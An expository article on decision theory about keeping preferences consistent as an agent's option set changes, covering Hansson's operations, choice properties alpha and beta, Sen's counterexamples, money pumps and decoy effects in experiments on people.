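# Keeping an agent's preferences consistent when its set of options changes

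## What an option set is and how it can change

In decision theory, an agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, has a preference when it holds one thing to be better than another, or the two to be equally good. The things it compares make up its option set, often called a menu or a set of alternatives. Theories of rational choice usually concern whether preferences over a fixed set are consistent, but in practice the set changes. Shops close, new treatments reach the market, a category turns out to contain two quite different things, and occasionally an agent abandons the whole scheme it used to describe its choices. Choice theory, the logic of preference and research on artificial intelligence all address how preferences should carry over when this happens.

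Sven Ove Hansson points out in *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001) that informal talk about preferences tacitly assumes a well-defined set of alternatives, which a formal model has to make explicit. The options in that set have to exclude one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of people who prefer having a dog to having a cat. This could mean that they prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog or, if they already own a cat, that they prefer having both animals to having only the cat. An option set of "dog only", "cat only", "both" and "neither" would give the preference a definite meaning.

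### Preferences as arrows

Take a person deciding where to have dinner, an example from Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*. Her option set holds an Afghan, a Bangladeshi and a Chinese restaurant. She prefers the Afghan to the Bangladeshi and the Bangladeshi to the Chinese. Draw each restaurant as a point and each preference as an arrow from the better option to the worse:

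Afghan → Bangladeshi → Chinese, with a further arrow Afghan → Chinese

The arrows together are her preference relation. In the LessWrong post *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav draws preferences the same way. If she considers two restaurants equally good, arrows run between them in both directions. If she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good, there is no arrow, and the two are incomparable. A free dessert at one of two equally good restaurants would make her prefer that one, but it may not if the two are incomparable. Some arrows are missing only because she hasn't thought enough about the options, and would appear if she did. Others may stay missing, as with someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

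Now suppose she samples the menus again and comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan, with her other preferences unchanged. The arrows run Afghan → Bangladeshi → Chinese → Afghan. This is a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start and includes at least one strict preference. A ring of ties is therefore not a cycle. A preference relation that compares every pair and contains no cycle is a ranking. Few of the possible patterns of arrows are rankings. Three options allow 64 patterns, not counting arrows from an option to itself, and only 13 of these are rankings, or 6 if ties are forbidden. Five options allow more than a million patterns and 120 rankings without ties.

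### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes as given

Over a finite set, any ranking corresponds to a utility function, which assigns each option a number, higher for preferred options. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do for the original three restaurants. So will 100, 2 and 1, since only their order matters. To give the gaps between the numbers a meaning one needs preferences over gambles, and the standard result here is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, that is, probability distributions over the options. An agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

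- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent holds a first lottery to be at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it holds the first to be at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in the agent's preferences, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in between.
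- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into each of two lotteries does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Suppose the diner finds a guaranteed dinner at the Bangladeshi restaurant exactly as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the Afghan restaurant and a 30 per cent chance of the Chinese. If we set the Afghan restaurant's utility at 1 and the Chinese restaurant's at 0, the Bangladeshi restaurant's utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

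All four axioms apply within a single option set. If a Danish restaurant opens, they do not determine what utility it should get or whether the Bangladeshi should keep its 0.7. Someone could prefer the Afghan to the Bangladeshi when three restaurants are open, prefer the Bangladeshi to the Afghan when only those two remain, and still satisfy every axiom on each set. Despite its name, the independence axiom allows this reversal, because it only restricts preferences between mixtures of lotteries within a set.

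niplav (2023) complains that the theorem starts from a set of options "not further elaborated on": is it finite, and where does it come from? Defenders, when pressed, tend to answer that the options are really entire histories of the universe. On that view options never appear or disappear, since the set already contains everything that could happen. niplav sees two difficulties, that the resulting utility function may not be computable and that any behaviour at all then counts as maximising some expected utility. For preferences over changing sets, the second difficulty is the more serious. The diner who switched could reply that "Afghan, with the Chinese place open" and "Afghan, with the Chinese place closed" belong to different histories, which she is free to value differently, and no inconsistency would be left to discuss. Besides, someone has to describe the histories in some vocabulary,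 and a new model of the world can replace the vocabulary too.

### Four ways a set can change

The simplest change is the removal of an option. When the Bangladeshi restaurant closes, its point disappears from the drawing along with every arrow that touches it. If the diner had ranked all the restaurants, the remaining ones are still ranked. But if she had only stated that she prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, nothing left in the record compares Afghan with Chinese. Drawing the implied arrow from Afghan to Chinese before deleting the point preserves that comparison.

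An option set can grow when new options are added. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group is choosing among three restaurants within walking distance when they discover that they have access to a car, which brings two more within reach. The old ranking does not include the new restaurants, so somebody has to ask the group where they would rank them, or guess from features that the new restaurants share with the old ones.

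Options can also split or merge. The Chinese restaurant might turn out to have two kitchens, one Sichuan and one Cantonese. Each could inherit the old option's arrows, but this is only a guess, since the diner may have ranked the restaurant low because of one bad Cantonese meal. No old arrow compares the two kitchens. Merging can do more damage. If two entries in a booking service turn out to be the same restaurant, and the diner had ranked one above the Afghan restaurant and the other below it, the merged option is now both above and below the Afghan restaurant. Her ranking has become inconsistent even though her tastes haven't changed.

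The largest change occurs when an agent's world model changes and its whole option set is replaced. niplav imagines someone who prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, and who then learns to classify animals as mammals, birds, fish and insects. Half of the land animals are mammals and half are insects, and the air and water animals each include a few mammals too. Every old option splits, the new option "mammals" combines parts of all three, and none of the old options remains in the new set. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called it an ontological crisis when an agent's world model changes like this but its values are still defined in the old terms.

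A machine that acts on someone's preferences will meet all four changes in ordinary use. An assistant might learn from a diner's past bookings where she likes to eat, and then book tables for her. Restaurants close and open. The assistant's categories came from whatever data its designers had, so some will be too coarse and others will be duplicates. When the designers replace its model of the city, its stored preferences may refer to categories that the new model lacks. The user's own view of the world also changes. niplav's example is a person who values the continuation of her life, reads Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, and comes to doubt that there is a fixed personal identity to be continued. She will probably try to carry the value over into her new way of thinking rather than drop it, and a system that serves her has to do the same. The user's preferences may also be inconsistent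 from the start. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives, as one reason to study how to repair preferences, the case of an assistant whose user is addicted to gambling. He has a cyclic preference that predictably loses him money at the casino, although he otherwise cares about money.

### Changed options and changed values

None of these changes requires the agent to change its mind about what is worth having. In 1995, Hansson introduced a classification of four operations on preferences that helps to distinguish changes in the options from changes of mind. Revision and contraction change the agent's preferences over a fixed set of alternatives. In a revision, the agent acquires a preference, such as "Chinese is better than Afghan", and in a contraction, it ceases to hold one. The other two operations change the set itself. Addition puts an alternative into the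 set under consideration, and subtraction takes one out.

The classification has no separate entry for splitting, merging or replacing options. A split could be represented as subtracting "Chinese" and adding "Sichuan" and "Cantonese", but this loses the fact that the new options were parts of the old one. That fact may be the best evidence available about where they belong in the agent's preference ordering.

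Revision raises its own difficulties, even though the options stay the same. When the diner comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, three rankings fit the new preference: Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan; or Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. Grüne-Yanoff defends a principle of conservatism, which says that an agent should make no unnecessary adjustments, partly because changing preferences uses resources and partly because long-range plans need stable preferences. If we count reversed comparisons, conservatism rules out the third ranking, which reverses all three pairs, but doesn't decide between the other two, which reverse two pairs each. Haret and Wallner apply the same principle in a model where an authoritative source supplies the new preference and the agent gives up no more of its old preferences than it must.

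Beliefs complicate the division, because a change in belief can change a preference while the options stay the same. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may well stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, although the shop sells the same toothpastes and she cares about her teeth as much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Jeffrey's model of such cases, which assigns a fixed value to every possible world and lets only the probabilities change. This works as long as the list of worlds stays the same. If a new world model changes the list, the fixed values still belong to the old worlds, so replacing the option set is a different problem from ordinary learning.

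It can be hard for an observer who sees only choices to tell which kind of change has taken place. A diner who switches from the Afghan restaurant to the Bangladeshi one on the day the Danish place opens may have changed her tastes, learned something from the opening, or let the mere presence of a third option affect how she ranks the other two. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that habits, addictions and fashions, which look like changes of preference, come from stable preferences and changed information about prices and incomes. The Stanford entry reasonably doubts that this covers every case, since people also seem to acquire and lose tastes.

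### Three requirements on a method

The restriction condition requires any two options to keep their relative order whatever other options are present. The Danish restaurant can enter the ranking at any place, but adding it must not reverse the order of the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants. The condition applies only to pairs of options that are available both before and after the change. If every option is replaced, it constrains nothing until someone supplies a translation map, a rule that specifies which old options each new one corresponds to and to what degree. Choice theorists work with related conditions on choices, known as properties alpha and beta.

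A method should also produce a consistent ranking on the new set. The usual argument against cycles is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer swaps her A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 10 cents each time. She ends with the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument works if stamps and money combine in this simple way and some sum, however small, is always worth paying for a preferred stamp.

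The case for comparing every pair is weaker. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the theorems usually cited do not show that agents who do not fit expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative. Also, a person who likes one of five objects best does not need to rank the other four. But a changing option set weakens this second point, because the favourite may be removed and the person would then have to choose among the others.

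Order independence concerns the timing of repairs. Let R be the original ranking, let g₁ and g₂ be two successive changes of the option set, and let f be the method that repairs any inconsistency. niplav states the condition for any number of changes; for two, it reads

f(g₂(g₁(R))) = f(g₂(f(g₁(R)))).

On the left the agent repairs its preferences once, at the end, and on the right it repairs them after each change. The results should agree, but they can differ. Suppose that at first only the Afghan and the Bangladeshi restaurants exist, and the diner prefers the Afghan with strength 1. A Chinese restaurant then opens. She prefers the Bangladeshi to the Chinese with strength 2 and the Chinese to the Afghan with strength 3, which completes a cycle. Suppose the repair method reverses the weakest preference in any cycle. If she repairs at once, she reverses her original preference and gets the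 ranking Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. When the Chinese restaurant closes, she still prefers the Bangladeshi to the Afghan. If she had waited until after the closure to repair her preferences, there would have been no cycle left and she would still prefer the Afghan. Immediate repair has therefore reversed her original preference even though the options are the same as at the start, and it has also broken the restriction condition.

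She could avoid this by protecting older preferences and reversing the weaker of the two new ones. That gives the ranking Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, and the Afghan stays ahead of the Bangladeshi whether she repairs early or late. In this example the protective rule meets all three requirements, but it lets a preference of strength 1 override one of strength 2 merely because the weaker one is older.

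## Choosing consistently when options are added or removed

The restriction condition applies to preferences, but often the only evidence of a person's preferences is what she picks. Choice theorists therefore state most of their consistency conditions in terms of a choice function, written C. For any non-empty set of options S, C(S) is the set of options that the agent would accept if she had to choose from S. C(S) is always a non-empty subset of S. If the diner would accept only the Afghan restaurant when choosing between it and the Bangladeshi one, C({Afghan, Bangladeshi}) = {Afghan}. If she would accept either, C({Afghan, Bangladeshi}) = {Afghan, Bangladeshi}.

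### Properties alpha and beta

Property alpha, or Chernoff's condition, requires an agent who accepts an option x from a set to still accept x when other options are removed. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, x ∈ S and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S). Suppose the diner accepts only the Afghan restaurant when the options are Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese. If the Chinese restaurant closes and she now accepts only the Bangladeshi, she violates alpha. The property also restricts choices when options are added. If someone always accepts exactly one option, a new restaurant can become her choice, but it cannot make her switch from one old restaurant to another.

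Alpha is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which can cause confusion because Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting and R. Duncan Luce's axiom about choice probabilities involve different conditions with the same name.

Property beta applies when options are added. If the agent accepts both x and y from a set, then from any larger set she must accept both or neither. Suppose the diner would accept either the Afghan or the Bangladeshi restaurant, and then a Chinese one opens. Under beta, she may accept the two old restaurants, all three, or only the Chinese. She may not accept the Afghan and reject the Bangladeshi, although alpha would allow it. Someone who never accepts more than one option at a time cannot violate beta, though she may well violate alpha.

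### The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference in 1938. It requires that if an agent accepts x from a set that also contains y, then whenever both are available, she accepts y only if she also accepts x. The diner in the earlier example accepts only the Afghan restaurant out of three. Once the Chinese restaurant closes, alpha lets her accept either the Afghan alone or both remaining restaurants, but the Weak Axiom lets her accept only the Afghan. If she also accepted the Bangladeshi from the pair, the axiom would require her to accept it whenever she accepts the Afghan and both are available, but she accepted only the Afghan when all three were open.

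The Weak Axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together, and the proof is short. Start with an agent who satisfies the axiom.

- Alpha: she accepts x from T, and S is a smaller set that still contains x. Let y be anything she accepts from S. She accepted x from T when y was available, so she cannot accept y from S without accepting x as well.
- Beta: she accepts both x and y from S, and accepts y from a larger set T. She accepted x from S when y was available, so she must accept x from T too.

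Suppose an agent satisfies alpha and beta. She accepts x from S and y from T, and both sets contain x and y. By alpha, she accepts both x and y from the pair {x, y}. Since she accepts y from T, beta implies that she also accepts x from T, as the Weak Axiom requires.

This half of the proof uses her choice from the pair {x, y}. If she is never offered that pair, she can satisfy alpha and beta and still break the Weak Axiom. When the record of choices has gaps, the choices can also satisfy the Weak Axiom and still be inconsistent. A diner who only ever sees two restaurants at a time could pick Afghan over Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi over Chinese and Chinese over Afghan. No two of these pairs share more than one restaurant, so she does not break the axiom. When all three are open, she breaks alpha whichever she picks, because she rejected each restaurant in one of the pairs. For records with gaps,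 *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) uses the stronger congruence axiom, which extends the Weak Axiom from direct comparisons to chains of them. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that choices satisfy the congruence axiom exactly when some ranking, possibly with ties, accounts for all of them.

An agent who has such a ranking and always accepts the best available options satisfies both properties. If x is at least as good as everything in T, it is at least as good as everything in any part of T, so alpha holds. For beta, suppose x and y are both best in S, which makes them equally good. If y is still best in the larger set T, then y is at least as good as everything in T, and by transitivity so is x.

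Beta needs this last step, which can fail for someone whose preferences are complete but not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. The drinker cannot taste a single grain, so she holds neighbouring cups equally good, but she prefers the unsweetened cup to the last one. Three cups are enough to show the failure if one step in sweetness is too small to taste but two steps together are noticeable. When she is offered only the slightly sweet cup and the sweetest cup, she accepts either. When the unsweetened cup is added, she rejects the sweetest but still accepts the slightly sweet one, so her choices violate beta while satisfying alpha.

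### Options the agent cannot compare

Incomparability has the same effect. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) retells the case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French (A-minus) and staying at home to look after his mother (B). Suppose he could also join on slightly better terms that let him contribute a little more to the fight (A). He prefers A to A-minus, written A → A-minus, but has no preference between B and either version of joining. If A-minus and B were equally good, he would prefer A to B, so they must be incomparable. Philosophers call this the small improvement test.

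A rule of accepting only options at least as good as all the others gives him nothing to accept from {A-minus, B}. He could instead accept every undominated option, that is, every option to which he prefers none of the others. This yields

C({A-minus, B}) = {A-minus, B}

C({A, A-minus, B}) = {A, B}.

Alpha holds, because if he prefers nothing in a set to x, he prefers nothing in any subset to x. Beta fails, because he accepts both A-minus and B when they are the only options, but once A is also available, he no longer accepts A-minus but still accepts B.

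He does not seem to have done anything wrong. Now that A is available, he has a reason to reject A-minus, because he could have something better of the same kind, but that is no reason to reject B. Beta is plausible if accepting two options means holding them equally good, since whatever beats one of two equals should beat the other. But his accepting A-minus and B meant only that he preferred neither. He has not broken the restriction condition either, because A-minus and B were incomparable before A arrived and still are. The set of options he would accept has changed, which can happen without any change in his preferences.

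People who design public policy routinely break beta in this way. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded, among other outcomes, total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. A rule is dominated if another does at least as well on every measure and better on some. The researchers identified the undominated rules and left policymakers to choose among them. If somebody devised a new rule that dominated just one of these, the policymakers would drop the dominated rule and keep the others.

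An observer who tries to infer an agent's preferences from its choices can get them wrong. A common method records x as at least as good as y if the agent ever accepts x when y is available. For Sartre's student, this method gives a tie between A-minus and B, a tie between B and A, and a strict preference for A over A-minus. The observer concludes that the student has intransitive ties, when he has no ties.

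Machines that optimise also have trouble with this distinction. A planner in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and so on, and picks the trajectory with the best total. With fixed weights and scores, the planner satisfies beta, but only because the engineers' weights produce a comparison between every pair of options, whether or not anyone would endorse it. Other systems keep every option that is undominated on the separate objectives. Wang points out that this set does not show which of its members are incomparable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be in the set because each does better on some objective, even though nobody finds it hard to choose between them.

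Hansson requires that a preference relation that guides choice continue to do so when some options are no longer available. He calls this restrictability. Suppose the diner prefers the Danish restaurant to all the others, but her preferences among the Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese restaurants form a cycle. Her preferences guide her choice while the Danish restaurant is open. When it closes, they no longer do, because she prefers some other restaurant to each one that remains. A finite set without cycles always has at least one undominated option, and removing options cannot create a cycle. Sartre's student has no cycles in his preferences, so he satisfies restrictability even though he violates beta.

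### Sen's counterexamples

The best-known reasons to break alpha come from Sen, the economist who named the property. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because one cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

In the encyclopedia's version of his most famous example, Erna is a dinner guest who can take an apple for dessert or take nothing. The apple is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, so out of politeness she takes nothing. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Thus

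C({apple, nothing}) = {nothing}

C({apple, nothing, orange}) = {apple}.

She accepts the apple from the larger set and rejects it from the smaller one, which breaks alpha. In another of Sen's examples, a visitor accepts a friend's invitation to stay for tea instead of going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. He rejected going home when the only alternative was tea, so this breaks alpha too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the visitor also breaks beta, but he doesn't under the encyclopedia's own definition, because he never accepts two options from the same set.

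Neither of them seems irrational. What their choices have in common is that the other options matter to the value of the one they pick, though they matter for different reasons. Erna cares about an option's position in the set. Being the last piece of fruit is not something an apple can do on its own. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already described a case of this kind in 1957, in which an arbitrator tries to limit how disappointed each of two people will be. To see how it works, suppose that he measures disappointment by how far each person falls short of the most she could have got, and that he wants the larger of the two shortfalls to be as small as possible. He can choose among three settlements, with payoffs to Ann and Beth in that order:

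| Settlement | Payoffs | Shortfalls with all three available | Shortfalls without settlement P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 0 | 0, 8 | – |
| Q | 6, 5 | 4, 3 | 0, 3 |
| R | 4, 8 | 6, 0 | 2, 0 |

With all three options available, he chooses Q, where the larger shortfall is 4. If P is removed, Ann can no longer get 10, so her shortfalls are smaller. The larger shortfall is now 3 under Q and 2 under R, so he switches to R. This violates alpha, even though he used the same rule both times.

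The visitor who leaves, by contrast, has learned something about his friend. Luce and Raiffa give a more innocent example. A customer offered fish or steak orders fish, because he doesn't trust an unknown restaurant with a steak. The waiter then says they also have frog's legs and fried snails. The customer changes his order to steak, because in his experience only good restaurants serve these dishes.

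Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether we can describe what the agent cares about without mentioning the set of options. "Not the last piece of fruit" refers to the set, while "a good steak" does not, since the menu only provides evidence that the steak is good. The cases also differ when the original set is restored. If the host takes the orange away again, Erna again has a reason to leave the apple. If the friend says he has just run out of cocaine, the visitor still knows what he has learned and will probably go home anyway. His choice depends on which sets he has seen in the past, so a function of the present set cannot represent it.

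Sen's remaining reason for breaking alpha is that some options are valuable because they give the agent the chance to reject them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate a closely related idea with a case from Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu. Someone who can choose among several newspapers reads the official government paper. The government then bans all the others except one that is fairly favourable to it, and the reader stops buying newspapers. The official paper is still for sale and its contents may be no worse, but reading it would now mean going along with the ban, rather than choosing it freely as before. Gaertner and Xu represent this refusal by letting C(S) be empty, which the usual definition forbids. If we count "no newspaper" as an option, the reader breaks alpha.

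### Redescribing the options

Defenders of alpha can reply that taking the apple was a different option in each case. In one case it meant taking the last piece of fruit, and in the other it meant leaving an orange. If so, a single ranking explains both of Erna's choices. She prefers taking an apple when fruit is left over to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last piece of fruit. The option she chose from the larger set is then missing from the smaller one, so her choices don't violate alpha.

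Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn the reply into a general method. For each option x, the modeller sorts the sets that contain x into groups within which choosing x has the same relevant features. For Erna's apple there are two groups, sets with other fruit and sets without. Each new option is an old option paired with the group that the present set belongs to. When the menu gives the agent information about x, each group contains the sets that lead the agent to expect the same thing of x. The customer might give the steak a 30 per cent chance of being good on the short menu and an 80 per cent chance on the long one, so the steak would count as two different gambles. If the original choices satisfy alpha or the Weak Axiom, so do the redescribed ones. Choices that broke alpha may, once redescribed, satisfy every condition discussed so far, including the congruence axiom.

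Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed a different repair, which removes the options that good manners forbid from each set instead of redescribing them. Erna can then choose only nothing from {apple, nothing}. This works for her, but it requires that she never break the rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might take the last mango, although he would have left the last pear. Redescribing the options can reflect that manners are only one of his considerations, which an outright ban can't do. A ban also doesn't suit the arbitrator's case well, because disappointment is a matter of degree and doesn't rule out any particular settlement.

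Redescription can make any pattern of choices count as consistent, which is a problem. According to a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. On hearing that there was also cherry, he said he would have the blueberry. We could describe his options as "blueberry pie when there is cherry" and "blueberry pie when there is no cherry", and say that he prefers the first to apple pie but not the second. In general, if every set forms a group of its own, no two sets have any option in common. Breaking alpha or the Weak Axiom is then logically impossible, so satisfying them is trivial. Treating entire histories of the universe as the options led to the same difficulty.

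So we need some limit on how finely we may divide options. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last piece of fruit deprives other people of it, so Erna may rationally care whether the apple is the last, and her options differ. Blueberry pie doesn't become any better when there is cherry pie in the kitchen, so the two descriptions of Morgenbesser's blueberry pie refer to the same option, and he has broken alpha. The diner who switches from the Afghan restaurant to the Bangladeshi one when a Danish place opens has also broken alpha, unless she has some reason to care about the Danish place.

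Broome's limit gives alpha some content again, but applying it requires a view about which preferences are rational, and alpha was supposed to be a test that works without one. The groups that Bhattacharyya and colleagues use depend instead on what the agent cares about, whether or not she ought to. Our diner might think it unlucky to eat at the Afghan restaurant when exactly three restaurants are open. On their approach, a modeller who knows about the superstition should include it in the description of the options, and the diner's choices may then be consistent. On Broome's approach, the number of open restaurants gives her no reason to prefer one dinner to another, so she remains inconsistent. An assistant that books her tables will predict her choices better if it takes the superstition into account, but no condition on choices can settle whether it should also try to correct her.

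Either way, Sen seems to have been right about his main point. Bossert and Suzumura thought that their repair reconciled his criticism with the theory he criticised. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, and they apply the same criticism to their own method. A modeller can redescribe Erna's apple only if he already knows that she cares about manners and what those manners require. If he sees her break alpha, he learns that either she is incoherent or his description of her options leaves out something that matters to her, but he can't tell which from her choices alone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also warn against assuming that there is always a hidden concern. Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, complains that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option remains the same from one set to another, and rely instead on intuition and modelling skill.

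Redescribing options also limits which preferences we can observe. The same bowl can never offer both "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple with an orange left over", so Erna's choices can't show directly which she prefers, although we could ask her. The argument that alpha and beta imply the Weak Axiom relied on choices from pairs, and many pairs of redescribed options can never occur. The appropriate test is therefore the congruence axiom, which uses chains of comparisons.

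### Exploitation by adding and removing options

If conditions on choices alone cannot distinguish Erna from Morgenbesser, perhaps whether they lose money can. The money pump works against an agent with cyclic preferences, and a similar argument applies to menu dependence. Suppose the diner prefers the Afghan restaurant to the Bangladeshi one when the Danish restaurant is closed, but has the opposite preference when it is open. She holds a voucher for dinner at the Afghan restaurant. A dealer opens the Danish restaurant, and she pays him a dollar to swap her voucher for a Bangladeshi one. He then closes the Danish restaurant, and she pays another dollar to swap back. She now has her original voucher and two dollars less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

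The argument assumes that she doesn't foresee what will happen. Suppose she knows that the Danish place will close before dinner. If she swaps, she will want to swap back later and will end up with the Afghan voucher and two dollars less. She should therefore refuse the original offer and keep both the voucher and the money, even though she prefers the Bangladeshi restaurant at that moment.

Uncertainty makes the matter less clear-cut. Say that a Bangladeshi dinner is worth four dollars more to her than an Afghan one if the Danish place is open at dinner time, and that if it is closed she will pay the dollar to swap back. Let q be the probability that it stays open. Compared with keeping her voucher, swapping gains her three dollars with probability q and loses her two dollars otherwise, so she should swap if

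3q − 2(1 − q) > 0, that is, if q > 0.4.

If she thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of staying open, she swaps. If it then closes, she has lost a reasonable bet. Someone with consistent preferences could lose money in the same way.

It also matters who controls the options. Restaurants mostly open and close for reasons unrelated to our diner, and if the Danish place opens and closes only once, these swaps can cost her at most two dollars. To keep taking her money, the dealer must be able to open and close the Danish place at will. The diner must also keep treating its opening as news about where she will want to eat, long after she should have noticed that he closes it every time. And the swaps must happen without any dinners in between. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a customer who chooses cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather. If he pays to change his order each time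 the weather changes, and eats what he orders, he gets what he wants every time. The same is true of the diner if she eats at the Bangladeshi restaurant while the Danish place is open.

Even when the dealer has all the control he needs, the agent's losses may not show that her preferences are inconsistent. Suppose Erna's host lets her take an apple while there is an orange in the bowl. He removes the orange, and she pays a little to put the apple back. He returns the orange, and she pays to have the apple again. Throughout, she prefers an apple with fruit left over to nothing, and nothing to the last piece of fruit. Her ranking of the redescribed options never changes. She loses money on every round because her host keeps making her situation worse and charging her to improve it. A landlord could do this to anyone by turning off the heating and charging tenants to turn it back on. Whether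 the voucher holder resembles Erna depends on whether she has a reason to care about the Danish restaurant, which again raises the question of how finely to describe her options. The scheme wouldn't work on the visitor who left when his friend offered cocaine. Withdrawing the offer doesn't change what he has learned about his friend, so he won't pay to come back for tea.

A dealer can also try to exploit incomparability. Sartre's student has A, his place with the Free French on the better terms, and the dealer offers him B in exchange. He has no preference between the two, so he may agree. If he is then offered A-minus for B, he may agree again. He has now gone from A to A-minus, which he likes less, without ever choosing something he thought worse than what he had. *There are no coherence theorems* gives a simple policy that prevents this, which is never to choose an option worse than one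 already turned down. Having turned down A, the student will refuse A-minus and keep B. The policy requires some memory, and it makes his choice from {A-minus, B} depend on whether A was once available, since he may accept either option if it wasn't but only B if he has given up A.

### Why one graph is not enough

This makes it hard to represent the diner's preferences with arrows. The draft post *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by niplav, lists choosing a from {a, b} but b from {a, b, c} among the inconsistencies that a directed graph cannot encode. The choice from the pair suggests an arrow a → b, while the choice from all three suggests b → a and b → c. In the version on their website, niplav wonders whether a graph with all three arrows might represent such an agent after all.

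A graph with arrows in both directions between a and b can't represent this agent's choices. If the arrows mean a tie, the graph implies that she would accept either option from both sets, but she accepts only a from one and only b from the other. If they mean two strict preferences, they form a cycle of length two, and neither option is undominated in either set. No other graph can represent her choices either, because accepting the best options and accepting the undominated ones both satisfy alpha on any graph for which they give an answer, and she violates alpha. She violates contraction consistency, not expansion consistency as niplav says, because she accepts b from the larger set and rejects it from the smaller.

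One could record an agent's preferences with a separate graph for every set of two or more options, but this requires 4 graphs for three options, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. A single graph could instead have separate points for "a when c is available" and "a when c is not". Her choices could not determine the arrows between these points, since she can never choose between them. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* still uses a single directed graph for preferences that do not involve lotteries. A repair method that starts from such a graph treats a → b and b → a as a tie or a contradiction, even if the agent has a good reason to switch from a to b whenever c is available.

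## How added options affect the choices of people and language models

Alpha and beta concern the options an agent would accept, but an experiment usually records only what someone picked on one occasion, and the same person might pick differently on another day. Researchers therefore compare how often people pick each option. In the standard test, one group chooses between two options, and another group chooses from the same two plus a third. The researchers then check whether adding the third option changed how often people picked one of the original two relative to the other.

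Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, give an example with six-packs of beer:

| Beer | Price | Quality rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

Suppose people choose between two products, a cheaper one called the target and a better one called the competitor. Neither dominates the other. A third product, the decoy, costs as much as the target but is worse, so the target dominates it. The competitor doesn't dominate the decoy, because it costs more. If adding the decoy makes people more likely to pick the target, this is called an attraction effect or decoy effect.

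Now suppose the third beer costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90. No beer dominates any other, but the $2.60 beer is in the middle on both price and quality. If this makes people or models more likely to choose it over the $1.80 beer, that is a compromise effect.

One of the two standards for judging such a change is Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio between the shares of the two original options to stay the same. This is too strict for groups of people. Suppose 50 out of 100 people pick the target beer and 50 pick the competitor. If a new beer, slightly better than the competitor at the same price, wins over 20 of the competitor's buyers, the ratio changes from 50:50 to 50:30, although nobody has changed which of the first two beers they prefer.

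Under the other standard, regularity, adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose any original option. If everyone picks a single option and satisfies alpha, regularity has to hold, because anyone who picks the target out of three beers would also have picked it out of two. So if the target's share rises by more than chance differences between the groups would produce, some people violated alpha. It's hard to excuse them as we excused Erna, because the decoy gives a buyer almost no new information about the other two beers, whose prices and ratings she can already see.

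### Decoys in experiments with people

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets, each described by two numerical attributes. Groups of 33 to 40 students saw each decoy. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. For beer, the four decoys changed the target's share by 20, −8, 18 and 10 points. Only about 2 per cent of choices went to the decoys.

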